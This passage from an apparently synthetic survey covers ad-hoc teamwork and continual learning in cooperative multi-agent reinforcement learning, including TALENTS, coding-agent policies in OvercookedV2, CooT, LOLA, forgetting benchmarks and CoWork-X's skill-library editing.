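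The wall in our kitchen makes this difficult, because the stove robot rarely sees what its partner does. *RecBayes* (2025) criticises earlier methods that needed the full state or the teammates' actions during a preliminary training stage. Its own method combines a recurrent network with Bayesian inference and does not need the full state or the teammates' actions at any stage.

Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *PADiff* that conventional reinforcement learning has another weakness, which is that it maximises a single average return, so a policy often collapses into one dominant behaviour where several ways of cooperating would be useful. Their policy is a diffusion model, which refines random noise step by step into an action, using predictions about teammates as it does so. The collapse doesn't always happen with conventional training, because the next method trains its agent with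 ordinary IPPO and still gets different behaviour for different partners. It does so because the agent is told during training which kind of partner it has.

### TALENTS: learning a set of strategies and choosing among them

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) introduced TALENTS, a four-stage method that learns partner types from recorded play.

A population of trained agents first plays 500 to 700 games of 2,400 steps each. A variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses data and reconstructs it, then learns from recordings of these games. The encoder turns 50 steps of an agent's play into eight numbers, which mark a point in a space of strategies. The decoder uses this point and the current observation to predict the agent's next 50 actions. Agents that play similarly end up close together in the space.

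**Finding types.** A clustering algorithm divides these points into groups, and a standard measure of how well separated the groups are sets their number.

In the third stage, TALENTS trains the agent that will work with strangers. At the start of each episode, the program picks a cluster and a point in it, and the decoder produces the partner's actions from that point. The agent receives the cluster's number, which raises or lowers its preference for particular actions, so it learns a suitable response to each type of partner.

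The last stage takes place during play with a new partner, when nobody supplies the cluster number. TALENTS gives each of the $K$ clusters a weight, starting with equal weights. After every step, it compares the partner's actual action $a$ with the decoder's prediction for each cluster $c$:

$$\tilde{w}_c \propto w_c \exp(-\eta\,\ell_c), \qquad \ell_c = -\log p(a \mid z_c, o)$$

$$w_c \leftarrow (1 - \alpha)\,\tilde{w}_c + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

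Here $z_c$ is a point from the cluster, $o$ is the observation, and $p$ is the probability that the decoder gave to the action. The first line moves weight towards clusters that predicted well, at a speed set by $\eta = 0.2$. The second line is the "fixed-share" step, which redistributes a fraction $\alpha = 0.4$ of the weight equally among all clusters. The agent then acts as it learned to with partners from the highest-weighted cluster.

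Sharing keeps the weights from becoming too one-sided. Suppose there are two clusters, left and right, with equal starting weights. The correct one always gives the partner's action a probability of 0.8, and the other gives it 0.4. Without sharing, 100 steps with a left-hand partner raise the odds of "left" to $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$ to one. If the partner then changes to the right, it takes another 100 steps to even the weights. If sharing is strong enough to keep the weight of "left" at or below about 0.55, one contrary step brings it below one half.

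In a direct test of this step, the program replaced the partner with a different one halfway through the game, at step 1,200. A version without sharing failed to update to the new partner and earned less in the second half. This fits the calculation above, since evidence from 1,200 steps can take about another 1,200 steps to cancel.

### How TALENTS performed with agents and people

The tests used a harder version of Overcooked with two recipes, three cooking stations and time limits on orders. TALENTS played with 12 partners it hadn't trained with, each having learned to favour or avoid certain jobs. The table compares it with two agents built from the same population of partners. GAMMA also trains with generated partners but doesn't sort them into types, and the best-response agent trains with the population directly. Standard errors are in brackets.

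| Layout | TALENTS | GAMMA | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 842 (36) | 574 (53) | 470 (52) |
| Hallway | 643 (81) | 513 (34) | 454 (87) |
| Ring | 648 (17) | 388 (17) | 640 (28) |
| Forced Coordination | 57 (9) | 48 (3) | 79 (9) |

TALENTS had the highest average in three of the four layouts, and it kept this lead when the training population came from either of two other methods. In Ring, its advantage over the best-response agent was too small to be meaningful with the first population, but it was large with the other two. The exception was Forced Coordination, where the two agents have strictly separate jobs and earn almost nothing if one is incompetent. TALENTS trained with many incompetent partners there, so it had few successes to learn from.

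The human study recruited 119 people online. Each person played three four-minute games on one layout, one each with TALENTS, GAMMA and the best-response agent, in random order. After exclusions for inactivity, teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either other agent. Participants also rated TALENTS as more fluent and trustworthy than the best-response agent. TALENTS was trained without human data, so some of what it learned about artificial partners carried over to people. The study compared whole systems, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from adapting during the game.

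TALENTS also has to see each of its partner's actions, which a robot can't do when a wall blocks its view. The mathematical guarantee for fixed share covers only how well the clusters predict the partner, not how many soups the team will serve.

### Kitchens that require a new convention in every game

Some failures with unfamiliar partners can be fixed without adaptation. In *OvercookedV2* (2025), Gessler, Ellis and colleagues traced much of the failure in the original Overcooked to situations the agents had never met in training. They trained agents by self-play, but started each episode from a situation collected from games between separately trained agents. This raised the cross-play score from 59 to 140 in the Counter Circuit layout, and from 138 to 193 in Forced Coordination, close to the self-play score of 200. High scores with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked can therefore come from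 training on a wider range of situations as well as from adapting to the partner.

Gessler and colleagues built a new version, Overcooked V2, in which wide experience isn't enough. In its two "test-time protocol formation" layouts, only one agent can see which dish the customer ordered, and the other has to cook it. The agents can signal by moving or by placing items on counters, but these signals have no preset meaning. A correct delivery earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20, and the agents find out whether each delivery was correct.

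Suppose an onion on the counter means one of two recipes to the cook and the other to its partner. If neither agent adapts, the pair loses 20 points on each of eight deliveries, or 160 in total. If the cook switches to the other meaning after the first mistake, the pair loses 20 points once and earns 20 on each of the remaining seven deliveries, for a total of 120.

Gessler and colleagues describe these as scenarios that no fixed policy can solve. They mean a policy with a fixed convention. An agent with fixed weights could still use its memory of past deliveries to change how it interprets a signal. Their agents had recurrent networks, but their self-play partners always used the same convention as they did, so the agents never had to work out a new one.

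### Coding agents that write adaptive policies

In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) solved these layouts with policies written as ordinary program code. They used a coding agent, which is a language model with tools for writing and running programs. They gave it a description of the game and two hours to write a policy for each role, and asked for policies that would work well with partners written independently. The agent could test its drafts only against each other. It had no internet access and couldn't see the simulator's source code.

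Each finished policy plays using only its own observations and a private memory, without calling the language model again. The program stays fixed, like the weights of a deployed network, and only the contents of its memory change. Chirra and colleagues ran each model six times with differently worded instructions, then played 1,024 games with each pairing of the resulting policies. The table compares the four strongest models with Gessler and colleagues' baselines, which come from ten seeds and 500 games per pairing.

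| Method | Simple: own partner | Simple: separate run | Wide: own partner | Wide: separate run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 145 | −81 | 194 | −30 |
| Other-Play | 121 | −3 | 175 | −11 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 35 | 6 | 95 | 23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 180 | 155 | 214 | 202 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 172 | 168 | 209 | 120 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 161 | 155 | 214 | 177 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 174 | 172 | 231 | 218 |

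The self-play teams scored below zero with unfamiliar partners because they delivered more wrong dishes than right ones. Other-Play and Fictitious Co-Play did little better than guessing, which would average about zero. The policies from coding agents scored only slightly lower with partners from separate runs, except on the wide layout with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

The code shows how some of the cooks form a convention. One cook, written by Claude Fable 5.1, keeps probabilities for 17 possible explanations of its partner's behaviour. For example, the partner standing on the left might mean the first recipe or the second, the direction it faces might be the signal instead, or there might be no signal. After each delivery, the cook updates the probabilities and uses them to choose the next dish, so its partner doesn't need to adapt.

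In other policies, both sides adjust. A sender written by GPT-6 Astra places a marker and watches which ingredient the cook adds to the pot. It records how the cook responds to each marker, reuses the markers that worked, and tries another if nothing happens for about 32 steps. The matching cook treats a changed marker as a correction if food is already in the pot, and it can set the unwanted dish aside. A sender by Claude Fable 5.1 has three ways of requesting the second recipe and switches to another if the cook misreads it or leaves the pot empty for too long.

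High scores between policies from separate runs don't alone prove that the policies adapted. Language models have read much of the same text, so two runs may start with the same natural convention, such as the left-hand position for the first recipe. Familiarity with the benchmark could also help. Both Claude models that Chirra and colleagues questioned could name all six of the benchmark's layouts, but GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any, and its policies still beat every baseline. On two new layouts, GPT-6 Astra's policies scored 66 and 77 when paired across separate runs, compared with 31 and 36 for IPPO. The policies' code is the most direct evidence of adaptation because it contains the steps for changing a convention.

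Weaker models did much worse. On the two layouts that require a new convention, GPT-5.6 Luna's policies scored 8 and 4 points when paired with policies from separate runs. Its self-play scores of 54 and 67 were also low, so it had trouble writing competent policies as well as adaptable ones.

The strong models also fell behind in Hanabi, where their best two-player self-play score was 21.93, compared with 24.53 for IPPO. When partners came from separate runs, the models scored at most 21.11, compared with 24.43 for IPPO with strong entropy regularisation. Chirra and colleagues suggest that conclusions that depend on a long history of hints are hard to write as explicit code, but that recurrent networks can learn to draw them from billions of steps of play.

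Coding agents had one clear advantage in Hanabi, which is that they can use written instructions. Chirra and colleagues gave some of them a guide to conventions that human players use, then tested the resulting policies with a bot that follows these conventions. Claude Fable 5.1's policies scored 20.25 with the guide, compared with 14.87 without it and 5.19 for Off-Belief Learning. A combined method trained a recurrent network by self-play while rewarding it for choosing the same actions as a coding agent's policy. It scored 24.14 with partners from separate runs and 21.97 with the convention-following bot when the coding agent was GPT-6 Astra.

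### Partners outside the training range

A policy's memory helps only with differences between partners that its training covered or its programmer anticipated. TALENTS can't represent a partner whose habits don't resemble any in its recordings, so it responds as it would to the cluster that best predicts that partner's actions. If every recorded partner left bowls on a counter, no cluster describes a cook who hands them over directly.

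*PopGen* (2026) measured how the range of training partners affects an agent's ability to adapt. With the same training budget, larger populations were more diverse and raised the team's reward when the agent was paired with its worst unfamiliar partner. In Overcooked, agents trained with narrow populations had rarely needed to fetch onions because their partners always did. When they met partners that didn't, they failed to take over the job.

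Adding more partners of the same sort may not help if the real partner is a person. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, gave artificial partners human limits. The task is to land a spacecraft, with the agent controlling the main engine and its partner controlling the side thrusters. The partners react 140 to 190 milliseconds late on average, pause after each action and miss small changes in speed and tilt. Each partner has its own delays and sensitivity.

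In preliminary tests, agents that trained with 45 such partners matched the strongest alternatives when paired with 50 new ones. They were also the only agents whose performance didn't depend on how their training partners had been produced. Simmons and colleagues report that the constrained partners play more like people than unconstrained agents do, but their study with human players is still to come.

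The setting can also fall outside the training range. In the foraging game, Zhang and colleagues found that agents trained by self-play or Fictitious Co-Play failed when the goals were in new places, even with familiar partners. An agent that can't do the task in a new setting can't make up for that by adapting to its partner.

### Memory that resets between episodes

Most of these agents start every episode with an empty memory. If an episode is one working day, the stove robot has to find out again each morning where the same cook leaves the bowls. It also cannot detect a drift of 1 cm a day in where the bowls are left, because it retains nothing from the day before.

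Developers can change the reset without updating any weights. *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) gives a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, a record of its recent episodes with the current partner. When an episode ends, the program adds it to the record and removes the oldest one. The record starts empty with each new partner.

Wang and colleagues first used MAPPO to train pairs of agents. One agent in each pair had hidden preferences, such as favouring certain jobs, and the other learned the best response. They then trained the transformer to predict the best-response agent's action from the current situation and a record of earlier games. In Overcooked and football, CooT did better with unfamiliar partners than population-based methods, methods that update weights during use, and earlier meta-learning methods. It also coped with sudden changes of partner,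 and human players preferred it.

CooT still forgets anything older than its record. The record also contains rewards, which a working kitchen may not measure.

An agent that adapts well over several games may be too slow to adapt during a single game. PACE, one of the methods that Wang and colleagues compared with CooT, learns to identify its partner over several episodes. In the TALENTS experiments, PACE had only one game and averaged 313 points, compared with 344 for the best-response agent and 606 for TALENTS. These preliminary results suggest that developers have to match an agent's memory to how quickly its partners change.

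### Partners that learn

TALENTS, CooT and the agents trained by Simmons and colleagues all learn to respond to partners whose policies stay fixed. Simmons and colleagues chose fixed partners to prevent private conventions. But a policy trained this way gets no practice with a partner that is learning from it, and adding more fixed partners doesn't solve this problem.

Weis and colleagues froze an agent that had learned to adapt within a game, then trained a new agent against it. The frozen agent still adapted in every game, but it couldn't change how it adapted. The new agent learned how the frozen one adapted and used this to steer it into cooperating on unfair terms, taking a larger share of the reward for itself.

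A kitchen team shares one reward, so the cook gains nothing by exploiting the robot. The cook might even use the robot's predictable reactions to lead it to a better convention. The remaining risk is that the two adjust at the same time and keep failing to coordinate, like the robot and cook who copy each other's last choice. Some policies in Chirra and colleagues' study avoid this by waiting before they change a signal and by treating a partner's change as a correction. However, the partners in that study adapted only within a game and started the next one with the same program and an empty memory.

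A human cook remembers the robot from one day to the next. Zintgraf and colleagues considered partners who learn from one game to the next, but left them out of their method. To include them, the agent would need a prior over the ways a partner might learn, and training would have to maximise the agent's return over all the games the two play together instead of a single game. This would make both inference and planning harder.

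## Updating the weights after deployment

If developers let the weights change after deployment, the agents can learn responses they didn't need with their training partners, but the new learning can also erase skills the team still needs.

### What it means never to stop learning

Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, apply the term to any problem in which "the best agents never stop learning". To make this exact, they start with a set of candidate policies, which they call a basis. For a neural network, the basis could contain every possible setting of the weights. A learning rule $\sigma$ picks a member of the basis after each history $h$, and the agent $\lambda$ acts as that member would:

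$$\lambda(h) = \sigma(h)(h)$$

The history appears twice because it determines both which policy the agent is using and what that policy does next. An agent stops learning if it reaches a point after which it always acts like the same policy in the basis, and a continual learner never reaches such a point.

Whether a policy with fixed weights counts as learning depends on the choice of basis, and Abel and colleagues prove that infinitely many bases can describe the same agent. Take a stove robot with fixed weights and a memory that tracks which counter the cook is using. If the basis contains recurrent networks, the robot is a single member of it and has stopped learning. If the basis contains only rules that map the latest observation to an action, the robot switches between rules whenever the cook changes counters, so it counts as a continual learner. Here the basis is the set of possible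 weight settings.

On that basis, a cook who switches between two counters at a constant rate doesn't pose a continual learning problem if some setting of the weights tracks the cook as well as possible, but a cook who keeps inventing new habits may well pose one. Behdin and colleagues cite an experiment in which the task kept switching and a Q-learner with a constant step size consistently beat one whose learning converged.

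There are three main ways to keep changing a team's weights.

| Design | Who computes the update | Data | How partners stay compatible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central retraining | A server, for the whole team | Everyone's pooled experience | All agents receive matching weights |
| Local learning | Each agent, for itself | Its own experience and the shared reward | Agents take turns, learn at different speeds or average weights with neighbours |
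| Learning that anticipates learning | Each agent, for itself | The same, plus knowledge of how its partner learns | Each agent allows for its partner's next update |

### Retraining from a central server

Two commercial systems described by Behdin and colleagues already keep learning after deployment. One of them, Cursor Tab, suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Like MAPPO, it learns on-policy, so its developers release a version, collect users' responses to it and use them to train the next version, in a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting system made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

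Since 2021, Lyft's system for matching drivers with riders has updated its value estimates from the outcomes of its own matches. Each match moves a driver and so changes which matches are possible next. Before the global launch, Lyft ran switchback experiments, which alternate between policies in the live service to compare their effects. The new system let drivers complete millions more rides a year and increased Lyft's annual revenue by over $30 million. Lyft's team attributes the improvement to online adaptation, but Behdin and colleagues report no comparison with a frozen copy of the same policy for either system.

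Cursor Tab and Lyft's algorithm show that learning in service can work, but neither is a CTDE team, and neither had to keep several separately acting policies compatible. Cursor Tab is one policy that answers separate requests, so its suggestions don't have to fit what another learned policy is doing at the same moment. Lyft's algorithm assigns drivers centrally, which makes it closer to a central controller.

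Cursor also has far more data than most teams would. It receives about 33 million requests in a two-hour cycle, while a kitchen team that acts once a second records 7,200 steps in the same time.

### When old and new versions meet

Central retraining produces policies trained to work together, but the robots may not all receive them at once. One robot may be offline or in the middle of a task when the update arrives. Until that robot is updated, the team runs a mix of old and new policies, and it can fail for the same reason as a team assembled from separate training runs.

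The climbing game shows what this can cost. Suppose the old version passes hot pots in the usual way, for a payoff of 7, and the new one uses the faster way, for 11. A mixed pair drops the pot and gets −30. If the versions are mixed for a fraction $\beta$ of the time until the next release, the update is worthwhile only if

$$11(1-\beta) - 30\beta > 7$$

which requires $\beta$ to be below about 0.098. With a new release every two hours, a changeover that takes more than about 12 minutes would lose more than the new version gains.

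Larger teams are more likely to have a mix of old and new weights. If each of four robots independently has a 50% chance of having received the update, all four run the same version only one time in eight.

The simplest remedy is for every robot to download the new weights but keep using the old ones until an agreed time between episodes, when they all switch. A recurrent agent should also start with an empty memory, because the new network can't be expected to interpret the old one's internal state. The new network can still use a record of past games, such as CooT's.

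If developers can't switch all the agents at once, they can include the old version among the new one's training partners. They can also test mixed pairs before release. Either precaution favours updates that keep existing conventions, so the team may have to give up improvements like the faster way of passing pots.

A human cook working with the robots receives no update. If retraining moves the robots' preferred bowl position from left to right, the cook has to learn the new position, even if the new version scores higher when paired with copies of itself. Developers can reduce this problem by training against recordings or models of the people who work with the robots, but those also go out of date.

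### Agents that learn separately

Without a server, each robot can learn from its own observations, actions and count of soups. Amato notes that any single-agent method can be used for this. But the convergence guarantee for independent policy-gradient learners holds only if they all run the same algorithm and update at the same time, so it no longer applies if a robot misses an episode or runs older learning software.

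*Dealing with Non-stationarity in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Timescale Learning* (2023) proves that learning doesn't always converge when agents learn independently, but does when they take turns. If each agent accepts only real improvements, the shared return never falls, and it converges because it has an upper limit. The team can still settle on a suboptimal return, such as 7 in the climbing game. The proof also assumes that each agent finds a true improvement during its turn, which noisy data can't guarantee.

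Taking turns is slow, so the same work proposes letting all the agents learn at once but at different speeds. The tray game shows why different speeds can help. Its expected reward is the product of the two robots' means, so each robot's gradient equals the other's mean. The means start at −0.25 and 0.25. If both robots use a step size of 1, both means become 0 after one update and stay there.

If the second robot instead uses a step size of 0.1, the means are 0 and 0.225 after one update and both 0.225 after two. The robots now push the same way, and their expected reward is about 0.05. The slower robot changed so little that the faster one could adjust to it. To share the learning fairly, the agents can take turns being the fast learner.

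Robots can also exchange what they have learned without pooling their raw data. In *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents* (2018), each agent updates its own critic and then averages the critic's weights with those of its neighbours:

$$\omega_i \leftarrow \sum_j c_{ij}\, \tilde{\omega}_j$$

Here $\tilde{\omega}_j$ is agent $j$'s critic weights after its own update, and $c_{ij}$ is their share in agent $i$'s average. Repeated averaging spreads information through the network, while each agent keeps its own actor. The method was designed for agents that have private rewards but whose shared goal is to maximise the team's average reward.

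Its convergence proof assumes that every agent observes the global state and everyone's actions, that messages can reach the whole network over time, and that the critics are linear functions of fixed features. It also assumes that the actors learn more slowly than the critics. The kitchen's wall violates the first assumption, and ordinary neural-network critics violate the linearity assumption.

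The proof also uses step sizes that shrink towards zero. This suits a fixed task, but once the steps have almost vanished, the agent can barely respond to a lasting change of partner, such as a new cook. With constant steps it can keep adapting to the cook, but it also keeps reacting to noise. A proof that the agent converges to a fixed policy is therefore little help when the agent must keep adapting.

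### How long a habit remains useful

Malenfant asks how long one agent's successful patterns of behaviour survive while its partners learn. In the kitchen, such a pattern might be checking for a bowl before ladling. Suppose the pattern occurs in a larger share of successful episodes than some chosen minimum, by a margin $m$. If the agent's own policy stays fixed, the pattern remains above the minimum for at least

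$$\left\lfloor \frac{m\,p_0}{c\eta\,(H-1)} \right\rfloor$$

updates by its partner. Here $p_0$ is the initial share of episodes that succeed, $H-1$ is the largest number of steps in an episode, and $c\eta$ is the most that one update can change the partner's policy, measured by total variation distance. It is proportional to the learning rate $\eta$, so a partner that learns half as fast leaves the habit useful for about twice as long.

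With a margin of 0.1, a success rate of one half, 50 steps and a maximum policy change of 0.0001 per update, the guarantee covers ten updates. If each update can change the policy by 0.01, it doesn't cover even one. PPO's updates can exceed 0.01, so the guarantee is more useful for showing which quantities matter than for scheduling retraining.

In a corridor task that Malenfant could solve exactly, the pattern's lifetime followed this inverse relation to the learning rate almost perfectly. An exploratory analysis of eight pairs of agents in a foraging game also linked the loss of such patterns to failure with old partners. If larger tests confirm this link, a team could monitor these patterns and retrain before its score collapses.

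### Learning that anticipates the partner's learning

An agent can also take its partner's next update into account when choosing its own. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced this idea as LOLA. Suppose agent 1 has weights $\theta_1$ and expected return $V_1$, and its partner is about to take an ordinary gradient step of size $\eta$:

$$\Delta\theta_2 = \eta\, \nabla_{\theta_2} V_2$$

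Agent 1 would normally follow the gradient $\nabla_{\theta_1} V_1$. LOLA adds a second term:

$$\nabla_{\theta_1} V_1 + \eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2\big)\,\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1$$

The last factor measures how agent 1's return depends on its partner's weights. The bracket measures how agent 1's weights affect the direction of the partner's learning. Together they steer agent 1 towards behaviour from which its partner will learn in ways that raise agent 1's return.

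In the tray game, both robots have the same expected return, $\mu_1\mu_2$, so the bracket equals 1. The first robot's ordinary gradient is 0.25. If both robots take steps of size 2, the extra term is $2 \times 1 \times (-0.25) = -0.5$. The total is −0.25, so the first robot keeps pushing towards the stove and lets its partner turn round.

| Robots using LOLA | New means | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
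| Neither | 0.25 and −0.25 | −0.0625 |
| First robot only | −0.75 and −0.25 | 0.1875 |
| Both | −0.75 and 0.75 | −0.5625 |

LOLA solves the problem when only one robot uses it. When both do, each expects the other to turn round, and they push against each other harder than before. This happens because the extra term in LOLA's update is based on a partner that learns in the ordinary way, and here the partner is using LOLA too.

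LOLA was developed mainly for agents with different rewards. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two LOLA agents learned to answer cooperation with cooperation, while ordinary independent learners mostly defected. To compute the extra term, an agent needs its partner's reward, learning rule and step size, and either the partner's weights or an estimate of them based on the partner's actions. Robots from one manufacturer could share all of this, but a human cook has no such weights to share, and the cook's learning rule is unknown.

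*A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2021) looks further ahead. Its method, Meta-MAPG, chooses starting weights $\phi_0^i$ from which agent $i$ will do well after several rounds of learning by everyone. For the return $G$ after $L$ updates, the gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[G\,\Big(\nabla \log \pi(\tau_0 \mid \phi_0^i) + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \nabla \log \pi(\tau_\ell \mid \phi_\ell^i) + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \nabla \log \pi(\tau_\ell \mid \phi_\ell^{-i})\Big)\Big]$$

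where $\tau_\ell$ is the play after $\ell$ updates, $\phi_\ell^{-i}$ stands for the partners' weights at that point, and every gradient is taken with respect to $\phi_0^i$. The first term covers the agent's current behaviour. The first sum adds the effect of its starting weights on its own later policies, and the second adds their effect on its partners' later policies, since the partners learn from games in which the agent took part.

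This calculation has to trace influence through the partners' updates, so developers do it in advance with simulated learning partners. After deployment, the agent makes ordinary updates, starting from the weights chosen this way. This resembles CTDE, except that central information prepares the agent to learn as well as to act. As with any training population, the benefit depends on whether real partners learn in a similar way to the simulated ones.

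### Forgetting and the loss of plasticity

When an agent keeps learning, new learning can damage useful older skills. Meinert and colleagues distinguish this problem, catastrophic forgetting, from loss of plasticity, in which earlier learning makes it progressively harder to learn anything new. Performance on an old task can also drop sharply as a new task begins and later recover, which is called a "stability gap".

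Forgetting happens because one set of weights serves every task. Suppose a single weight $w$ works best at 1 with the old cook and at −1 with the new one. Training only with the new cook moves it to −1, and nothing in the new data shows what has been lost. A penalty for leaving the old value changes the loss to

$$(w+1)^2 + k(w-1)^2$$

which is lowest at $w = (k-1)/(k+1)$. With $k = 0$ the agent forgets the old cook completely. With $k = 9$ the weight stays at 0.8, so the agent remembers the old cook but learns little about the new one.

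A real network has many weights, and not all of them matter for every skill. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) estimates an importance $F_{t,i}$ for each weight $i$ after each task $t$, then penalises changes to the important ones:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{t}\sum_i F_{t,i}\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_{t,i})^2$$

Here $\theta^*_{t,i}$ is the value of weight $i$ at the end of task $t$, and $\lambda$ sets how strong the protection is. The penalties accumulate, so after many tasks the network can hardly change. Online EWC instead keeps one running importance value for each weight and multiplies it by a factor such as 0.9 after each task. With a factor of 0.9, if all tasks matter equally, the combined penalty never exceeds that of ten tasks. However, the protection for old skills gradually fades.

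Experience replay instead mixes stored examples from earlier tasks into each new batch. This is awkward for an on-policy method like MAPPO.

### Five Hanabi partners in a row

Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Coordination As a Realistic Scenario for Lifelong Learning*, measured forgetting in an agent that trained with a sequence of partners. They first trained more than 100 Hanabi agents by self-play, using ten methods and a range of network designs. One agent then continued training with five others in turn, while the weights of those five stayed fixed.

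The table shows results, converted to Hanabi's 25-point scale, for a set of partners that initially played badly with the learner. Forgetting is the average drop from the learner's best earlier score with a partner. SGD and Adam are optimisers. Adam scales the step for each weight separately, and in these results the learner adapted faster to new partners with Adam than with SGD.

| Training | Average score with all five | Points forgotten |
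|---|---|---|
| No protection, Adam | 9.8 | 15.0 |
| Online EWC, Adam | 13.8 | 7.0 |
| Experience replay, SGD | 12.5 | 1.3 |
| All five partners together, Adam | 17.5 | 0 |

No protected learner matched the one that trained with all five partners together, so meeting partners one at a time hurt performance. The unprotected learner recovered some of the loss by making a few updates with each old partner before the test, which raised its average from 9.8 to 13.0.

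Learning from the sequence also improved the learner's play with unfamiliar agents. With experience replay, its average score with 20 agents produced by various methods rose from 8.23 to 16.32, while its score with a copy of itself fell from 23.89 to 20.91. The learner had replaced some of its private conventions with play that worked with more partners.

The learners used independent Q-learning, and the benchmark has no MAPPO or IPPO baseline. Its partners' policies were fixed. Nekoei and colleagues' preliminary experiments with partners that also learned suggested that this was "extremely difficult for current methods".

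### A sequence of generated kitchens

*MEAL* (Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2025) tested IPPO and MAPPO by training teams on a series of generated Overcooked kitchens, one at a time, without access to the earlier ones. A score of 1 equals the estimated best that one agent could do alone, so scores above 1 show useful teamwork. Each kitchen gets 100 million training steps, which took about two minutes on one graphics processor but would take a real team over three years at one step a second.

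The table gives average scores over all the small kitchens at the end of training, with five seeds. PackNet reserves part of the network for each task and freezes that part afterwards.

| Algorithm | No protection | EWC | Online EWC | PackNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.61 | 1.75 |
| MAPPO | 0.09 | 1.08 | 1.57 | 1.61 |
| HAPPO | 0.10 | 1.47 | 1.80 | 1.63 |

All three algorithms forgot almost everything when trained without protection against forgetting. MAPPO's centralised critic made little difference, which is unsurprising because every agent could see the whole kitchen. MAPPO kept much of what it had learned once protection was added, so its training method does not rule out continual learning.

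Some problems appear only in longer tests. Over ten kitchens, IPPO scored 1.60 with EWC and 1.55 with online EWC. Over 100 kitchens, the EWC score fell to 0.23, as one would expect from a penalty that keeps growing, while the online EWC score was still 1.45.

Larger teams forgot more. In medium-sized kitchens with online EWC, the forgetting score (the proportional loss on earlier tasks) was 0.06 for two agents and 0.82 for four. Tomilin and colleagues suggest that extra agents get in each other's way and make it harder to tell whose actions earned the reward.

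One test of plasticity repeated a sequence of ten kitchens ten times with IPPO. Average performance in the later rounds was 20% lower than in the first, and the share of almost inactive neurons rose from 41% to 51%. The decline was milder than in earlier studies of single agents, possibly because each kitchen had its own output layer.

Those output layers are also a serious limitation. Without them, scores in the small kitchens fell to about a third, but using them requires the program to know which kitchen the team is in. Meinert and colleagues count such task labels as privileged information that a deployed agent would not receive. They also point out that giving every task its own model avoids forgetting but uses more memory with each new task.

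The team's score can also hide changes in how its members cooperate. With online EWC in the small kitchens, the forgetting score was 0.06 for performance but 0.28 for the difference between the agents' behaviour. The agents still delivered soup but divided the work differently. A retrained team can cope with this change because both agents change together, but a human partner or a robot still running the old version might not.

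In a separate test, one PPO agent trained with eight fixed partners in turn, including a human-like planner and one that only fetched onions. The agent learned to work with each partner, but without a method to limit forgetting, its score with that partner collapsed almost as soon as training with the next one began. Online EWC preserved much more of these scores, especially with the earliest partners.

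### Teams that change size and formation

Marzi, Hendawy and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied tasks in which the links between agents also change. In their benchmark, GRAFO, agents must move into a formation. They are given one agent's target position but not that agent's identity, and must work out the rest from a graph of the connections between agents.

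The basic learner was InforMARL, which builds on MAPPO and passes messages between connected agents. The agents keep passing messages during execution, so they don't act on local observations alone. InforMARL solved three-agent and five-agent formations every time when it trained on each separately. When it trained on one and then the other, in either order, its median success rate on the first fell from 100% to 0%.

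After the first task, Marzi and colleagues' remedy, FROG, freezes the part of the network that processes the graph. The part that chooses actions continues to learn, with EWC or a similar method to limit forgetting. Over six tasks with three to seven agents, FROG had an average final success rate of 69%, compared with 38% when the frozen part had random weights. It reached 99% success on new tasks, but success on earlier tasks still dropped by 33 percentage points on average.

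Freezing one part of the network also makes the first task more important. Some versions of FROG had trouble learning the later formations when the sequence began with the smallest team, but did better when it began with the largest. Developers can choose the order in a benchmark, but a deployed team has to learn from tasks and partners in the order they arrive.

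## Improving a deployed team by editing skills, code or memory

Retraining a network can damage abilities the team still needs. Developers can instead keep the weights fixed and edit what the agents use while acting, such as written notes, stored skills or program code. A language model usually writes the edits, and in many of these systems the agents are also language models.

The approach goes back to two methods from 2023. In Reflexion, a language model reviews what went wrong in an attempt and adds its notes to the prompt for the next one. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, stores skills as code in a growing collection. Lin and colleagues object that written reflections are hard to turn into fast, reliable action.

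A MAPPO actor has no notes or code to edit, since its only inputs are observations and its own memory. To use this approach, developers would have to replace the network with a policy that can follow instructions, or put editable code around it. CooT's record of recent games is similar to editable notes, but it works because the developers trained the network to use one.

### How CoWork-X rewrites its rules

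CoWork-X, which Lin and colleagues introduced in February 2026, learns only between games. During a game, two agents act from a shared skill library, stored as a Python file, without using a language model. After the game, a language model rewrites the file.

The library represents cooking as a hierarchical task network, which breaks a goal into smaller tasks until each one is an action. To make a beef burger, for example, an agent cooks beef if none is ready, fetches bread if there is none, assembles the burger and serves it. The agent checks each action's conditions before taking it. Separate code, which the language model doesn't edit, handles walking and picking things up.

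One cycle goes as follows:

1. Both agents play a 500-step game with the current library.
2. The program logs each failed action, with the state of the kitchen two steps before and after it. It also records any agent that stays idle for 100 steps in a row, and how the agents' actions divide between preparing, cooking and serving.
3. A language model receives the log, the score, the current library and the best earlier library. It can change rules, go back to the earlier version or leave everything as it is.
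4. The program checks that the new file is valid and allows up to three retries.
5. Both agents play the next game with the new file.

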